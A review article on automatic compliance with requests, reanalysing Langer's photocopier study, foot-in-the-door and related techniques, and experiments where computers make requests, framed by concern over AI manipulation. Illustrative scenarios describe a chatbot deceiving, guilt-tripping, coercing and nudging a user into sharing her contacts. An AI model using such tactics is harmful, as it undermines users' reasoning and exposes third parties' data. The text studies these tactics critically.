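# Automatic compliance with requests from machines, and manipulation by AI systems

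## Requests, cues and manipulation: the basic concepts

Automatic compliance means granting a request because of its surface features, such as the asker giving a reason or sounding official, without paying much attention to its content. Psychologists have studied it between people since the 1970s, and later researchers asked whether people respond to computers and robots in the same way. The spread of chatbots has added a practical worry that AI systems might exploit this habit to get people to act against their own interests.

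In an invented case, Nadia uses a chatbot on her phone to plan her week. One evening the chatbot writes, "Please allow access to your contacts, because I need them to help you." A box appears with two buttons, and she taps Allow.

### Compliance, persuasion, obedience and trust

Nadia has complied, meaning that she did what the chatbot asked. Compliance describes what a person does, whatever they believe. She may think the request is pointless and tap Allow just to close the box. Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does, so the chatbot's message is an attempt at persuasion whether or not it works. The attempt can also partly succeed, as it would if Nadia came to believe that sharing her contacts was a good idea but still refused because the phone belongs to her employer.

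Obedience is compliance with an order from someone the person believes has the authority to give it. Nadia's tap would have been obedience if the box had come from her employer's security department with the words "Grant access now". Trust is an attitude. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) adopts an older definition of it as the "willingness to depend" on another party despite possible bad consequences. Nadia can trust the chatbot and refuse, or distrust it and comply because she is late for a train. Counting taps in an experiment is therefore a poor way to measure trust, and a questionnaire about trust does little to show who would tap.

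### Heuristic cues

Social psychology has two well-known theories of how Nadia might have come to tap: the elaboration likelihood model of Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, and the heuristic-systematic model of Shelly Chaiken. As Liao and Sundar (2022) explain in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, both theories hold that a person can process a message systematically, by evaluating its content carefully, or heuristically, by noticing a cue that brings to mind a rule of thumb and using that rule to make a quick judgement. Petty and Cacioppo call these the central and peripheral routes. Both theories predict that people rely on cues when they lack the motivation or ability to examine the content.

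If Nadia were processing the request systematically, she would ask why planning a week requires phone numbers, where the numbers will go, and whether she could type in only the two that matter. If she were processing it heuristically, she would go by the word "because", the courteous tone and the familiar logo.

Each of those features is a heuristic cue, a surface feature of a message or its source that prompts a quick judgement without study of the content. A cue has an effect only if the user already has a heuristic, or mental rule, that applies to it, so a logo does nothing for someone who has never heard of the company. Liao and Sundar describe a survey in which 2,500 people judged websites and mentioned the look of the design more often than any other cue. In focus groups with 109 people, participants relied on reputation, other people's recommendations and agreement between sites. Heuristics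 can also prompt a quick refusal, as when these participants marked a site down because it seemed to be selling something.

Relying on cues is often sensible. Nobody can investigate every permission box, and El-Sayed and colleagues cite the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that under uncertainty, simple rules built on experience often lead to better decisions than long analysis. A cue is worth following as long as it accompanies the thing it stands for. When a person gives a reason for a request, there is usually a real reason behind it, since the person may have to defend it. A language model can produce a believable sentence in almost any context, so a chatbot's stated reason may be weaker evidence than a colleague's. Liao and Sundar recommend "expensive" cues partly for this reason, because a signal that takes resources to display is harder for a dishonest developer to imitate.

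### Mindlessness, scripts and social rules

Mindlessness is a stronger notion than heuristic processing. The psychologist Ellen Langer uses the word for acting out a familiar routine without attending to the details of the present case. Such a routine is called a script, a learned sequence of steps for a recurring situation, such as when someone asks for a small favour, gives a reason and gets the favour. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) asked whether people follow scripts in complex social interactions as well as in activities like walking and typing. Their best-known tool is the placebic reason, a phrase worded as a reason that adds no information, such as "because I have to make copies" from someone waiting at a photocopier.

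The chatbot's sentence comes close to being one. A planning assistant presumably makes every request to help, so Nadia learns nothing new from the clause. A real reason would be "because you want to invite six people on Friday and I have numbers for two of them."

Heuristic and mindless compliance are hard for an observer to tell apart, because Nadia taps Allow in both cases. In the heuristic case, she notices that the chatbot has given a reason and judges, even if only briefly, that a request with a reason deserves a yes. In the mindless case, she makes no judgement about the request. Psychologists soon disputed which description fits such behaviour, as the title of a partial replication of Langer's study, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), indicates.

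Scripts often embody social rules, such as reciprocity, the rule that a favour calls for a favour in return. The chatbot could use this rule by writing Nadia a packing list she had not asked for and then requesting her contacts. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists doing someone a small favour before making a request as a manipulative tactic. Foot-in-the-door means getting a small request granted first so that a larger one is more likely to succeed. The chatbot could do this by asking for Nadia's calendar on Monday and, once she had agreed, her contacts on Tuesday.

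These rules developed among people. The claim that people also apply them to computers is called "computers are social actors", or CASA. Reeves and Nass (1996) called people's dealings with computers, television and new media "fundamentally social and natural". Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, argued that people apply social rules to computers mindlessly, which needs separate evidence. For example, Nadia may say "please" to her chatbot out of habit, or because she has decided that politeness gets better answers.

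Anthropomorphic cues are humanlike features of a machine, such as a name, small talk or a face, which designers can add or remove. People may also trust a program because it seems like a machine. The machine heuristic is the rule of thumb that machines are more accurate, objective or secure than people. It might lead Nadia to give a program an address book that she would never show to a human assistant.

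### Manipulation and its neighbours

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The table applies the paper's distinctions to the contacts request. The table's wording for nudging comes from *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023).

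| Form of influence | How it works | The contacts request in this form |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Relevant facts and sound reasons, with the goal in the open | "You want to invite six people and I have two numbers. You can allow access or type in the other four." |
| Manipulation | Bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning | "Remember how bad you felt when you forgot your sister's birthday?" |
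| Deception | Deliberately causes a false belief | "The numbers never leave your phone", from an app that uploads them |
| Coercion | Forcibly restricts the person's options | The app deletes her saved plans unless she taps Allow |
| Nudging | Rearranges the choice without removing options or changing what they cost | A large, bright Allow button beside a small grey "Not now" |

Akbulut and colleagues class deception as a special case of manipulation, as do most of the AI papers here. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also records the opposite view, that manipulation is a special case of deception. The birthday message is an argument against that view, because Nadia really did forget and really did feel bad. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real recent crashes. According to *Inter-Agent Influence*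 (2026), which concerns AI agents acting on one another, a deceiver has to identify what the target cannot check, which in Nadia's case includes where her phone numbers go.

People use heuristics all day, often wisely. If the reference to exploiting biases and heuristics covered every appeal to a heuristic, even a tidy web page would count as manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore also require that the influence be likely to degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of the person's decision-making. By that standard, the chatbot's original sentence is a borderline case. It is phrased as a reason but has almost no content, which counts against it. However, a moment's thought would expose most of what it hides.

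Philosophers have not agreed on what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. Each has counterexamples. If manipulation has to be hidden, nagging and guilt trips do not count, since their targets usually see what is going on. If every non-rational influence counts, so do graphic warnings about smoking and a smart suit at a job interview. Defining manipulation as trickery leaves out peer pressure, while defining it as pressure leaves out lies. Some philosophers have given up on a strict definition and instead describe a cluster of features that a case can have to varying degrees.

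Carroll and colleagues analyse manipulation by AI systems in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and they think covertness is probably necessary. They class influence that a person notices as persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she does not. Nadia sees the purpose of the birthday message at once, so on their account it must be persuasion or coercion, yet "coercion" seems the wrong word for something she can dismiss with a tap. In ordinary usage the message is a guilt trip, and guilt trips are a form of manipulation, which seems a better description here.

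Intent is hard to apply for a different reason. In Carroll and colleagues' sense, a chatbot has an incentive to use a phrase if the phrase raised its reward during training. They reserve "intent" for a system that can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. Nadia's chatbot might say "because I need them to help you" only because people who rated its replies liked explanations. The encyclopedia entry describes an account by the philosopher Michael Klenk that would still cover this case. In his account, a manipulator only has to influence someone while disregarding whether the method reveals any reason to go along.

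The disagreement carries over into policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, says that the line between manipulation and rational persuasion is contentious in practice and that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Any count of manipulative cues (tactics in a model's replies that researchers class as manipulative) therefore depends partly on which tactics the researchers include. One team may count an appeal to guilt that another considers a fair reminder.

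### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm that influence can cause. Process harm comes from how the influence works. Influence that bypasses or counters a person's reasoning, or exploits her biases, damages her autonomy even if everything turns out well. Outcome harm occurs when the influence leaves the person worse off.

Process harm and outcome harm can each occur without the other. Suppose the birthday message works, the chatbot starts sending reminders, and Nadia never forgets her sister's birthday again. She has suffered process harm but no outcome harm. Suppose instead that the chatbot gave full and accurate reasons, Nadia agreed after thinking them over, and a month later thieves copied the company's database. She has then suffered outcome harm through rational persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues give a similar example, in which an AI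 system persuades someone through argument to eat a healthier diet and the person then develops an eating disorder. In the contacts case, the scam calls would go to Nadia's friends, who never used the chatbot, so a study of its users would miss the harm to them.

Writers disagree about whether process harm matters when the outcome is good. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always involves process harm. The encyclopedia entry cites Shlomo Cohen's contrasting view that manipulation is not even typically bad, because much of it smooths social life, as when someone quietly calms another person's insecurities. The entry also includes the example of a friend who manipulates a woman into keeping to her own decision to leave an abusive partner. It seems plausible that he acts rightly on balance, but that finding another way would still have been better. If so, the process can be objectionable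 even when the result is good, and the distinction between process harm and outcome harm is worth keeping.

### The chain of claims

Five claims connect Nadia's tap to the worry about manipulation by AI: people respond to heuristic cues, machines can supply those cues, the response is unthinking, AI systems use such cues, and harm follows. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, though it is easy to move from one to the next without it.

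The natural way to test whether people respond to a cue is to have askers make the same request with and without it, in random order, and count who agrees. The request should be real, since what people say they would do is a weak substitute for what they actually do. To show that machines can supply the cue, researchers have to repeat the comparison with a computer, robot or chatbot as the asker. To show that machines do this as well as people, researchers also need a human asker in the same experiment.

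A high compliance rate alone cannot show that people are responding without thinking, because a thoughtful person might also grant a trivial favour. Comparisons are more informative when thinking would change the answer, as with a placebic (empty) reason and a real one, a large request and a small one, or a hurried user and one with time to spare. Asking people afterwards is not fully reliable either. Carroll and colleagues point out that subjects may be mistaken about how a system works, and that asking whether it changed their behaviour may predispose them to say yes.

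Evidence that AI systems use such cues has to come from what the systems write. Akbulut and colleagues use the term "propensity" for how often a model uses manipulative cues. It matters whether someone told the model to manipulate, because a model following such an instruction shows only what is possible. Only records of ordinary use can show how often manipulation happens to people like Nadia.

Efficacy is the extent to which people's beliefs or actions change after they talk to the model, compared with a group that did not. It has to be measured separately from propensity, because in Google DeepMind's experiments the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict success. A change in beliefs or actions is also not necessarily a harm. Carroll and colleagues cite a test on which an action harms a person only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Applying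 this test to Nadia would require knowing how things would have gone for her had the chatbot never asked. Researchers cannot ethically inflict serious harm to find out, so they use small stakes in the laboratory. Conclusions about serious harm then depend on inference from those results or on observation of real use.

However, harm can occur even if some of the earlier claims are false. If the chatbot falsely assures Nadia that her friends' numbers will stay on her phone, she can think for ten minutes, reason correctly, and still hand them over.

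## Field experiments on requests between people

Much of the case for automatic compliance rests on three field experiments that Langer and colleagues published in 1978. In the best known, a stranger at a library photocopier asked people to give up their turn. The other two used letters and office memos.

### The photocopier experiment

The experimenter sat in the library of the City University of New York's Graduate Center, within view of the copier. When someone had laid their papers on the machine and was about to put in the money, the experimenter walked over and asked to go first. The request began "Excuse me, I have 5 pages" (or 20) and continued in one of three ways, chosen at random:

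- No reason: "May I use the xerox machine?"
- Placebic reason: "May I use the xerox machine, because I have to make copies?"
- Real reason: "May I use the xerox machine, because I'm in a rush?"

Langer and colleagues approached 120 people. They counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more. The head counts in the table were calculated from the percentages and group sizes they reported.

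| Favour | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

The placebic reason should have worked no better than no reason if people were listening to the content, and as well as the real reason if they were following a script in which a favour plus a reason leads to a yes. The results for the small favour matched the script. The results for the large favour matched careful listening, because only the real reason seemed to help, although that difference was not statistically significant. Langer and colleagues concluded that people act mindlessly when a request takes little effort and start to think when it takes more.

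One weakness of the design is that the experimenters could randomly assign the wording but not the size of the favour, which depended partly on how many pages the other person had brought. People with long documents were more likely to be in the top row of the table, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypotheses. He got fewer agreements than his colleague, who did not know them, but the effect of the wording did not differ detectably between the two.

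### How much the result can bear

The comparison that made the study famous, 60 per cent against 93 per cent, involved only 30 people. Fisher's exact test, which suits groups this small, gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven if the totals were fixed.

Of the 30 people, 23 agreed and 7 refused, and 6 of the 7 who refused had heard no reason. If the placebic reason made no difference, any 7 of the 30 were equally likely to be the ones who refused, and there are 2,035,800 ways to choose 7 people from 30. In 75,075 of those ways (5,005 × 15), exactly 6 of the 7 are in the no-reason group, and in another 6,435, all 7 are. The probability of a split at least this lopsided in the predicted direction is therefore (75,075 + 6,435) ÷ 2,035,800, or about 0.040. Including equally lopsided splits in the opposite direction doubles it to 0.080.

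Langer and colleagues predicted the direction of the effect, so the lower, one-sided p-value is defensible. But the more usual two-sided p-value is above the conventional threshold of 0.05, and it would have been 0.21 if one more person in the placebic group had refused.

Their own test gave a clearer result because it addressed a different question, comparing the placebic and real reasons combined with no reason. Fisher's test on that grouping gives a p-value of about 0.01, which is fair evidence that offering some reason helps with a small favour. But that claim is less surprising, because half of the combined group had heard that the asker was in a rush, and a thoughtful person might well give way to someone in a rush.

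The theory also depends on the placebic reason working better for small favours than for large ones. The estimated gap is 33 percentage points, with a standard error of about 19, so the data are compatible with no gap. Langer and colleagues reported the overall comparison of the three wordings as significant at the 0.05 level, but the statistic they printed (F = 3.02, with 2 and 108 degrees of freedom) gives a p-value of about 0.053.

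The finding may still be true despite these problems, but they are a good reason to repeat the experiment with several hundred people. If the effect is real, its size is probably exaggerated, because with 15 people in a group only a very large difference can look convincing.

Some of the 14 people who agreed might have ignored the odd wording because they were busy judging that five pages would take a minute and that the stranger seemed polite. Langer and colleagues conceded something close to this, writing that their subjects' minds need not have been blank and that they may have been thinking about something other than what the experimenters considered relevant.

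### Letters and memos

The remaining two experiments did not involve a person standing at the copier. In one, Langer and colleagues mailed a pointless five-item questionnaire to 40 physicians and 40 people picked from the Manhattan telephone directory. One item asked whether movies or plays were more enjoyable. The cover letter had no letterhead. It either requested or demanded the questionnaire's return, and was either signed "George L. Lewis" or unsigned.

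The team assumed that people are used to signed requests and unsigned demands, and called these congruent. It called unsigned requests and signed demands incongruent. The physicians returned 55 per cent of the congruent letters and 32 per cent of the incongruent ones. The pattern was reversed among the people from the directory, who returned 20 per cent of the congruent letters and 37 per cent of the incongruent ones.

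A planned comparison of the physicians' congruent letters with all the other conditions was significant. Langer and colleagues had expected congruence not to matter to the directory group because they assumed these people had less experience with such letters. They later suggested that the group was used to letters from employers and managers, which have a different style. That may be right, but it needs a new test because they proposed it after seeing the results.

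They also ran an experiment with office memos, and this time they first measured what kind of memo people were used to. They collected 83 memos from the wastepaper baskets of 20 secretaries at the Graduate Center and found that 68 per cent were unsigned requests. They then sent 40 secretaries a memo through the internal mail whose only instruction was to return it "immediately" to Room 238, which did not exist in the building. The memo had four versions, and ten secretaries received each one.

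| Wording of the memo | Signed "John Lewis" | Unsigned, with a reference number |
|---|---|---|
| Demand ("This paper is to be returned") | 60% returned it | 50% |
| Request ("I would appreciate it if") | 70% | 90% |

The familiar form had the highest compliance rate, at 90 per cent, compared with an average of 60 per cent for the others. Langer and colleagues reported this difference as significant, but they must have used a one-sided test. Fisher's test gives weaker evidence, with p-values of 0.08 one-sided and 0.12 two-sided, because the difference depends on ten people who received the familiar memo.

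The lowest figure in the table may be the more interesting one. Half of the secretaries returned even the least successful version of the memo, which contained only a request to return it. No requester was standing there, so the awkwardness of refusing a stranger face to face cannot be the reason. Nadia's permission box resembles this memo more than the request at the photocopier, as does the computer that researchers later used to give people placebic reasons.

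It is less clear that the secretaries acted without thinking. Langer and colleagues held that anyone who considered the memo would have ignored it. But a thoughtful secretary might have returned it because somebody in the building presumably wanted it back, returning it took ten seconds, and ignoring an instruction at work might cause trouble. The experiment shows that a familiar format and an office setting can be enough to get people to comply with a trivial request, but not how much thought they give it.

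### Folkes's studies and Langer's reply

In *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, Valerie Folkes ran another version of the photocopier experiment, comparing reasons that had the same form but differed in how good an excuse they made. In her first study, with 82 people, some askers gave a reason outside their control, "because I feel really sick", and others gave one within their control, "because I don't want to wait". People agreed less often when they heard the second reason. If the form of a reason were enough to make people agree, both should have worked equally well.

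In two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, reasons within the asker's control again led to less compliance than the wordings Langer had used. Neither study reproduced Langer's pattern. In a fourth study, Folkes gave 69 undergraduates instructions meant to make them think harder about the requests. She concluded from their pattern of compliance that people process such requests in depth.

Her results are strong evidence against the popular version of the claim, that any "because" will do, and they are also hard to reconcile with the 1978 paper. Langer and colleagues had argued that people start to pay attention when a message has an unusual structure or when granting the request takes effort, but that unusual content alone is not enough. "Because I don't want to wait" is rude to say to a stranger, but its structure is ordinary, so the theory does not explain why people would react to it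 when the favour is small. The failures to reproduce Langer's pattern are weaker evidence, since a study of 42 people could easily miss a real effect.

Langer and her co-authors replied in the same journal in 1985. They saw nothing in Folkes's results to change their position that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. This position accurately summarises their own data, since the placebic reason had only ever seemed to work for the small favour, but it is very hard to refute. Such a theory has to specify in advance when people will think and when they will not. The 1978 paper had named two conditions, but the reply left the task of specifying them better to later research.

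Others who cite the study have mostly left out this caution. Daniel Kahneman, in a 2003 article based on his Nobel lecture, wrote that people rejected plain requests and accepted almost any statement in the form of an explanation. But in the study, 60 per cent of people granted the plain request when the favour was small, and 76 per cent refused the placebic one when the favour was large. The linguist Mark Liberman objected in *Generalization and truth* (2009) that Kahneman had turned a difference in rates between two groups into a statement about people in general.

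Jonah Berger's business book *Magic Words* (2023) credits the effect to the word "because", and the Colorado Judicial Branch has turned the research into tips for probation staff. The claim about a magic word is poorly supported when the results for small and large favours are combined. Of the 40 people who heard each wording, 37.5 per cent agreed with no reason, 50 per cent with the placebic reason and 62.5 per cent with the real one. The placebic reason therefore raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11, and the real reason raised it by 25.

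### Foot-in-the-door and other techniques

Many other experiments have tested techniques for getting people to agree to requests, and most of the techniques came from practice. Dolinski (2016), in *Techniques of Social Influence*, describes psychologists watching waiters, car dealers and charity collectors at work and then testing their techniques in experiments. A common scheme, by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, groups the techniques under six principles: reciprocity, consistency with earlier commitments, social proof (doing what others do), liking, authority and scarcity.

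The foot-in-the-door technique starts with a small request and relies on people's desire for consistency to get them to agree to a larger one. In one field study, women who had accepted a card demonstrating breast self-examination were more likely to schedule a gynaecological examination later. In the door-in-the-face technique, the asker starts with an extreme request, expecting a refusal, and then retreats to the real request so that the other person feels they owe a concession in return. In the low-ball technique, the asker reveals worse terms only after securing agreement.

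The average effects are small. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, find a correlation of about 0.15 to 0.17 between receiving the first, small request and granting the larger one. If half of all the people in an experiment agree to the larger request, this means that roughly 42 per cent agree without the technique and 58 per cent with it. In one of these meta-analyses, nearly half of the foot-in-the-door studies found no effect or a reverse one. The compliance rates of 60 and 93 per cent in the photocopier experiment correspond to a correlation of 0.39, more than twice the usual size, which is another reason to suspect that the result is an overestimate.

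Genschow and colleagues directly replicated the original door-in-the-face experiment in 2021. Of the people who first refused an extreme request, 51 per cent agreed to a smaller one, compared with 34 per cent of those who heard only the smaller request. However, a 2012 meta-analysis by Feeley and colleagues found that the technique increased the number of people who agreed but had no statistically reliable effect on whether they followed through. This matters for assessing harm, because people who agree to a request but never carry it out lose very little.

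The evidence for low-balling is somewhat better. Burger and Caputo's 2015 meta-analysis gives an odds ratio of 2.47, enough to raise agreement from 40 per cent to about 62, though the effect depends on conditions such as the same person making both requests. Barton and colleagues (2022) combined 416 results on scarcity and found that it modestly increases intention to buy. Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, the best-known evidence on authority, concern orders rather than requests.

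These techniques can be worth using for a charity that approaches thousands of people, and they could be for a fraudster who does the same. They usually don't change any one person's answer, because most people who agree would have agreed anyway, and most who would have refused without the technique still refuse.

### Whether the techniques reduce thought

Dolinski writes that researchers have reached no consensus on how these techniques work, and his account of a walk through Wrocław shows why it is hard to tell by watching people. He always accepts flyers, though he usually drops them in the next bin. He takes them because some of the people handing them out are paid by the flyer and taking one is no trouble to him, but to an observer this would look like a reflex. On the same walk, he bought an air freshener from a man because the man had helped him find a parking space. He then felt slightly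 cheated and resolved not to agree to everything else people offered him.

A better test varies the quality of the argument that comes with the request. If a technique makes people think less, a poor argument should be almost as effective as a good one, whereas if it makes them think more, the difference in compliance should grow.

Brannon and Brock (2001) offered restaurant customers a product that some could buy only that day and others could buy at any time that year. Customers heard either a strong or a weak argument for buying it. Those with only one day responded more to the quality of the argument than those with a year, contrary to the expectation that time pressure makes people accept an offer without thinking.

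*A Test of the Automaticity Assumption of Compliance Tactics* (Conner, Miller and Brannon, 2014) applied the same logic to students who drank alcohol. The foot-in-the-door group signed a promise not to drink on one night of the coming week. The door-in-the-face group received a written request to give up alcohol for a month and have their names printed in the campus newspaper. A control group received no initial request. All the students then read either a factual message about drinking, which other students had rated moderately persuasive, or a weak message based on opinion. They then estimated how likely they were to avoid drinking to excess for a week.

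| Initial request | Likelihood after the weak message | Likelihood after the neutral message |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 77% |
| Foot-in-the-door | 67% | 83% |
| Door-in-the-face | 67% | 84% |

The quality of the message made no significant difference when there was no initial request. It seemed to matter after either technique, and students who then read the weak message were less willing to comply than students who had received no initial request. With the neutral message, neither technique did significantly better than simply asking. These results are the opposite of what the automatic account predicts.

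The experiment measured only what 129 students said they would do, and its key statistical result is right at the 0.05 threshold. Following the usual practice, Conner and colleagues also excluded 4 students who refused the small request and 15 who agreed to the extreme one. Excluding those 15, the most agreeable students, could have lowered the door-in-the-face figures. The exclusions cannot explain the foot-in-the-door result, because the 4 students removed from that condition were the less agreeable ones.

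Conner and colleagues also describe a 2001 experiment by Millar that supports the same conclusion. People were more willing to keep a four-day record of their meals if they had first turned down a request to keep one for a month, provided that the record would benefit them or a health organisation. When the asker said it would help with his own research, the technique backfired, which suggests that people had noticed who would benefit.

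The best evidence on the other side comes from experiments on sudden changes of emotion. *Cognitive Structuring and Its Cognitive-Motivational Determinants as an Explanatory Framework* describes experiments in which drivers found an apparent parking ticket that was actually an advertisement, or jaywalkers heard a whistle from a prankster rather than a policeman. In their relief, they were more likely to fill in a tedious questionnaire or give money to an orphanage. The usual explanation is that they were briefly mindless, although people who have just escaped a fine might simply feel generous.

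*Mindlessly Polite* (2017) reports laboratory experiments that tried to observe thinking directly. After a swing between contrasting emotions, participants were more likely to carry out a senseless request, said less in response to it, and recalled less information. Politeness could explain why they said less, but it explains the poorer recall less easily. Together, the findings are reasonable evidence that people can briefly think less after such a swing. They do not show that an ordinary favour or a small first request has the same effect.

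### The depleted self-control account

Janssen, Fennis and colleagues (2008) proposed that an ordinary first request does have this effect, because answering an asker's opening questions uses up a limited supply of self-control. People who have run low on it then fall back on simple cues such as the asker's authority. Fennis, Janssen and Vohs (2009) supported the idea with six field and laboratory experiments in *Acts of Benevolence*. In the first three, complying with the opening requests of a foot-in-the-door script left people with less self-control, and this loss statistically accounted for their greater willingness to help a charity. In the others, people with weak self-control, whether temporary or lasting, complied more because they relied on reciprocity, liking and consistency. Fennis and Janssen (2010) concluded in *Mindlessness Revisited* that the technique itself produces the mindlessness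 it depends on.

This explanation depends on self-control running down with use, which is now doubtful. In *Failure to Replicate Depletion of Self-Control*, Xu, Demos and colleagues (2014) report four studies with students and members of the public. They measured self-control, gave some participants the tiring task of crossing out letters, then measured it again by how long people could squeeze a handgrip or how well they did on a test of conflicting words and colours. They found no evidence that the task depleted self-control.

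Others had defended the idea by arguing that depletion affects only people who believe willpower is limited. *Does willpower mindset really moderate the ego-depletion effect?* (Carruth, Ramos and Miyake, 2023) describes the statistical evidence from the original 60-participant study of that claim as shaky. A student thesis at the University of Twente, where Fennis and Janssen had worked, tested for depletion after an initial request and found signs of the opposite, but its results were marginal and a student thesis is weak evidence.

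Xu and colleagues did not test requests, so their failure does not directly overturn the compliance experiments. People with habitually weak self-control may still rely more on cues, whether or not self-control runs down over ten minutes. But their response depends on the cue, and some cues favour refusal. In *Mindless resistance to persuasion*, Janssen and Fennis found in four experiments that low self-control helped people resist when the situation offered them an easy rule for saying no.

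A simpler explanation for much everyday compliance is that saying no is unpleasant. People may know they would prefer to refuse but agree anyway to avoid an awkward moment. On this account, they are thinking, often uncomfortably, about the asker's feelings. *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer* reports two preregistered laboratory studies in which the askers told some people exactly how to phrase a refusal. Those people felt freer to decide than people told only that they could refuse, although the findings do not establish that they would refuse more often.

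## Experiments in which a computer or chatbot makes the request

In experiments since the 1990s, people have compared colours, taken on boring tasks and given away personal information because a computer program asked them to. If people agree to requests mainly because refusing is awkward, computers should get fewer favours than people do, since a computer has no feelings to hurt. These experiments can't test that prediction because none of them included requests from a human for comparison.

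### A computer that had been helpful

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, gave 76 people two tasks that seemed unrelated. In the first, a computer appeared to search the web for information the person needed and returned either very useful or mediocre results. In the second, a computer asked for help building a colour palette that would match human perception. People helped by comparing colours on the screen, and could do as much of this as they liked. Half of them did the second task on the same computer as the first, and the other half used a different but identical one.

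| After very useful search results | Same computer | Different computer |
|---|---|---|
| Colour comparisons completed | 11.0 | 5.9 |
| Time spent | 104 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Number correct | 4.47 | 3.19 |

People were apparently responding to what the particular computer had done for them. Everyone in the table had received equally useful results, so if the help had simply put them in a good mood or made them grateful to the experimenters, those who switched to a second machine should have worked as hard as those who stayed on the first. Moving to another machine might have put people off, but then it should have had the same effect on those who had received mediocre results. Fogg and Nass found that the effect of changing machines depended on how good the help had been.

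The participants may not have been returning a favour, though. They might reasonably have put in more effort because a computer that had searched well seemed likely to make good use of their colour judgements too. The experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from reciprocity, because participants had not seen how well the unfamiliar computer performed.

Fogg and Nass also reported retaliation. After mediocre help, people who stayed on the same computer made more mistakes and were in a worse mood than people who moved to a different one. Fogg and Nass had predicted that those who stayed would give less help, but they reported differences only in mistakes and mood, not in the number of comparisons or the time spent. The "number correct" is a doubtful measure of careful work, because people who made more comparisons had more chances to get one right. If it covers every comparison, people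 who had received useful help got 41 per cent right on the same computer and 54 per cent on a different one.

Something is also wrong with the printed statistics. The paper gives a t value of 14.60 for the difference in comparisons, which with 19 people in each group would put the averages almost five standard deviations apart. Experiments on helping practically never find a difference that large. The number makes more sense as an F value, which is the square of t when there are two groups. The averages would then be about 1.2 standard deviations apart, which is still a big effect, although the helpful computer gained only about 44 seconds of each person's time.

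Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012), in *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*, tried to replicate the effect with a related experiment from Fogg's doctoral thesis. Psychology students at the University of Utah imagined that they had survived a plane crash in the desert and ranked seven salvaged items by their importance for survival. A helpful computer searched its database for 22 seconds, offered relevant facts and awarded the student 47 points out of 50. An unhelpful one stopped searching after 2 seconds, offered trivia about the history of flashlights and awarded 13. The computer then asked the student to rank colours by brightness, saying that if it developed the best colour-sorting program, its database would go onto every machine in the lab.

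The helpful computer did not get significantly more favours than the unhelpful one. Because the study had no different-computer condition, a positive result would have been hard to attribute to reciprocity rather than good mood. But both should have favoured the helpful computer, so the missing condition does not explain the negative result.

However, the sample of 54 students was too small to settle the matter. The students performed 11 favours on average, with a standard deviation of more than 11, so the study would probably have missed a true difference of five favours, about what Fogg and Nass found. Gerritsen and colleagues had also removed seven students who did an exceptionally large number of favours. If most of those seven had used the helpful computer, removing them could have hidden the effect.

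Gerritsen and colleagues suggested that students who had grown up with computers might no longer respond as people did in 1997. They also found that, among students who used the helpful computer, the less agreeable ones did more favours. They had expected the opposite if people treat computers as they treat each other. This correlation comes from a couple of dozen students and needs to be replicated. The two studies make it plausible that people sometimes make a small effort to help a computer that has helped them, but they are poor evidence of how often people do this or how much effort they make.

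### Placebic reasons from a computer

*Mindlessness and gaining compliance in Computer-Human Interaction* (Liang, Lee and Jang, 2013) applied the photocopier question to computers. A computer agent asked people to do boring tasks. The request was small, medium or large, and it came with no reason, a placebic reason or a sufficient reason, making nine versions in all.

The experiment was meant to separate two explanations of mindlessness. The first is that people have limited attention, so some features of a message may set off a response before they can examine the rest. Liang and colleagues objected that researchers on social responses to computers often assumed such a limit, and that they usually measured how people perceived a computer instead of what they did for it. The second explanation is that people could examine the request but lack the motivation, because the matter seems unimportant.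 Liang and colleagues attributed this view to Langer and colleagues, whose placebic reason had seemed to work for a small favour but not for a large one.

If Nadia can't think the chatbot's request for her contacts through, the word "because" could get her to comply whether it asks for one phone number or her whole address book. But if she only lacks the motivation to think it through, the empty reason should stop working once she sees that something important is at stake.

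In their simplest forms, the two explanations predict different patterns across the nine versions:

| Size of request | If people are unable to think it through | If people are not motivated to think it through |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Either reason beats no reason | Either reason beats no reason |
| Medium | Either reason beats no reason | The placebic reason starts to lose its advantage |
| Large | Either reason beats no reason | Only the sufficient reason helps |

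An experiment can distinguish between the explanations only if it includes larger requests as well as small ones and measures how the effect of the placebic reason changes.

The data fitted the motivational account. CITlab, a laboratory run by two of the experiment's three authors, says on its website that mindless participants complied when the computer gave any reason with "because", while attentive participants complied only when it gave a proper one. The experimenters varied the request, so the same person might be mindless about a two-minute task and attentive about an hour-long one, although the summary makes mindless and attentive participants sound like two types of people.

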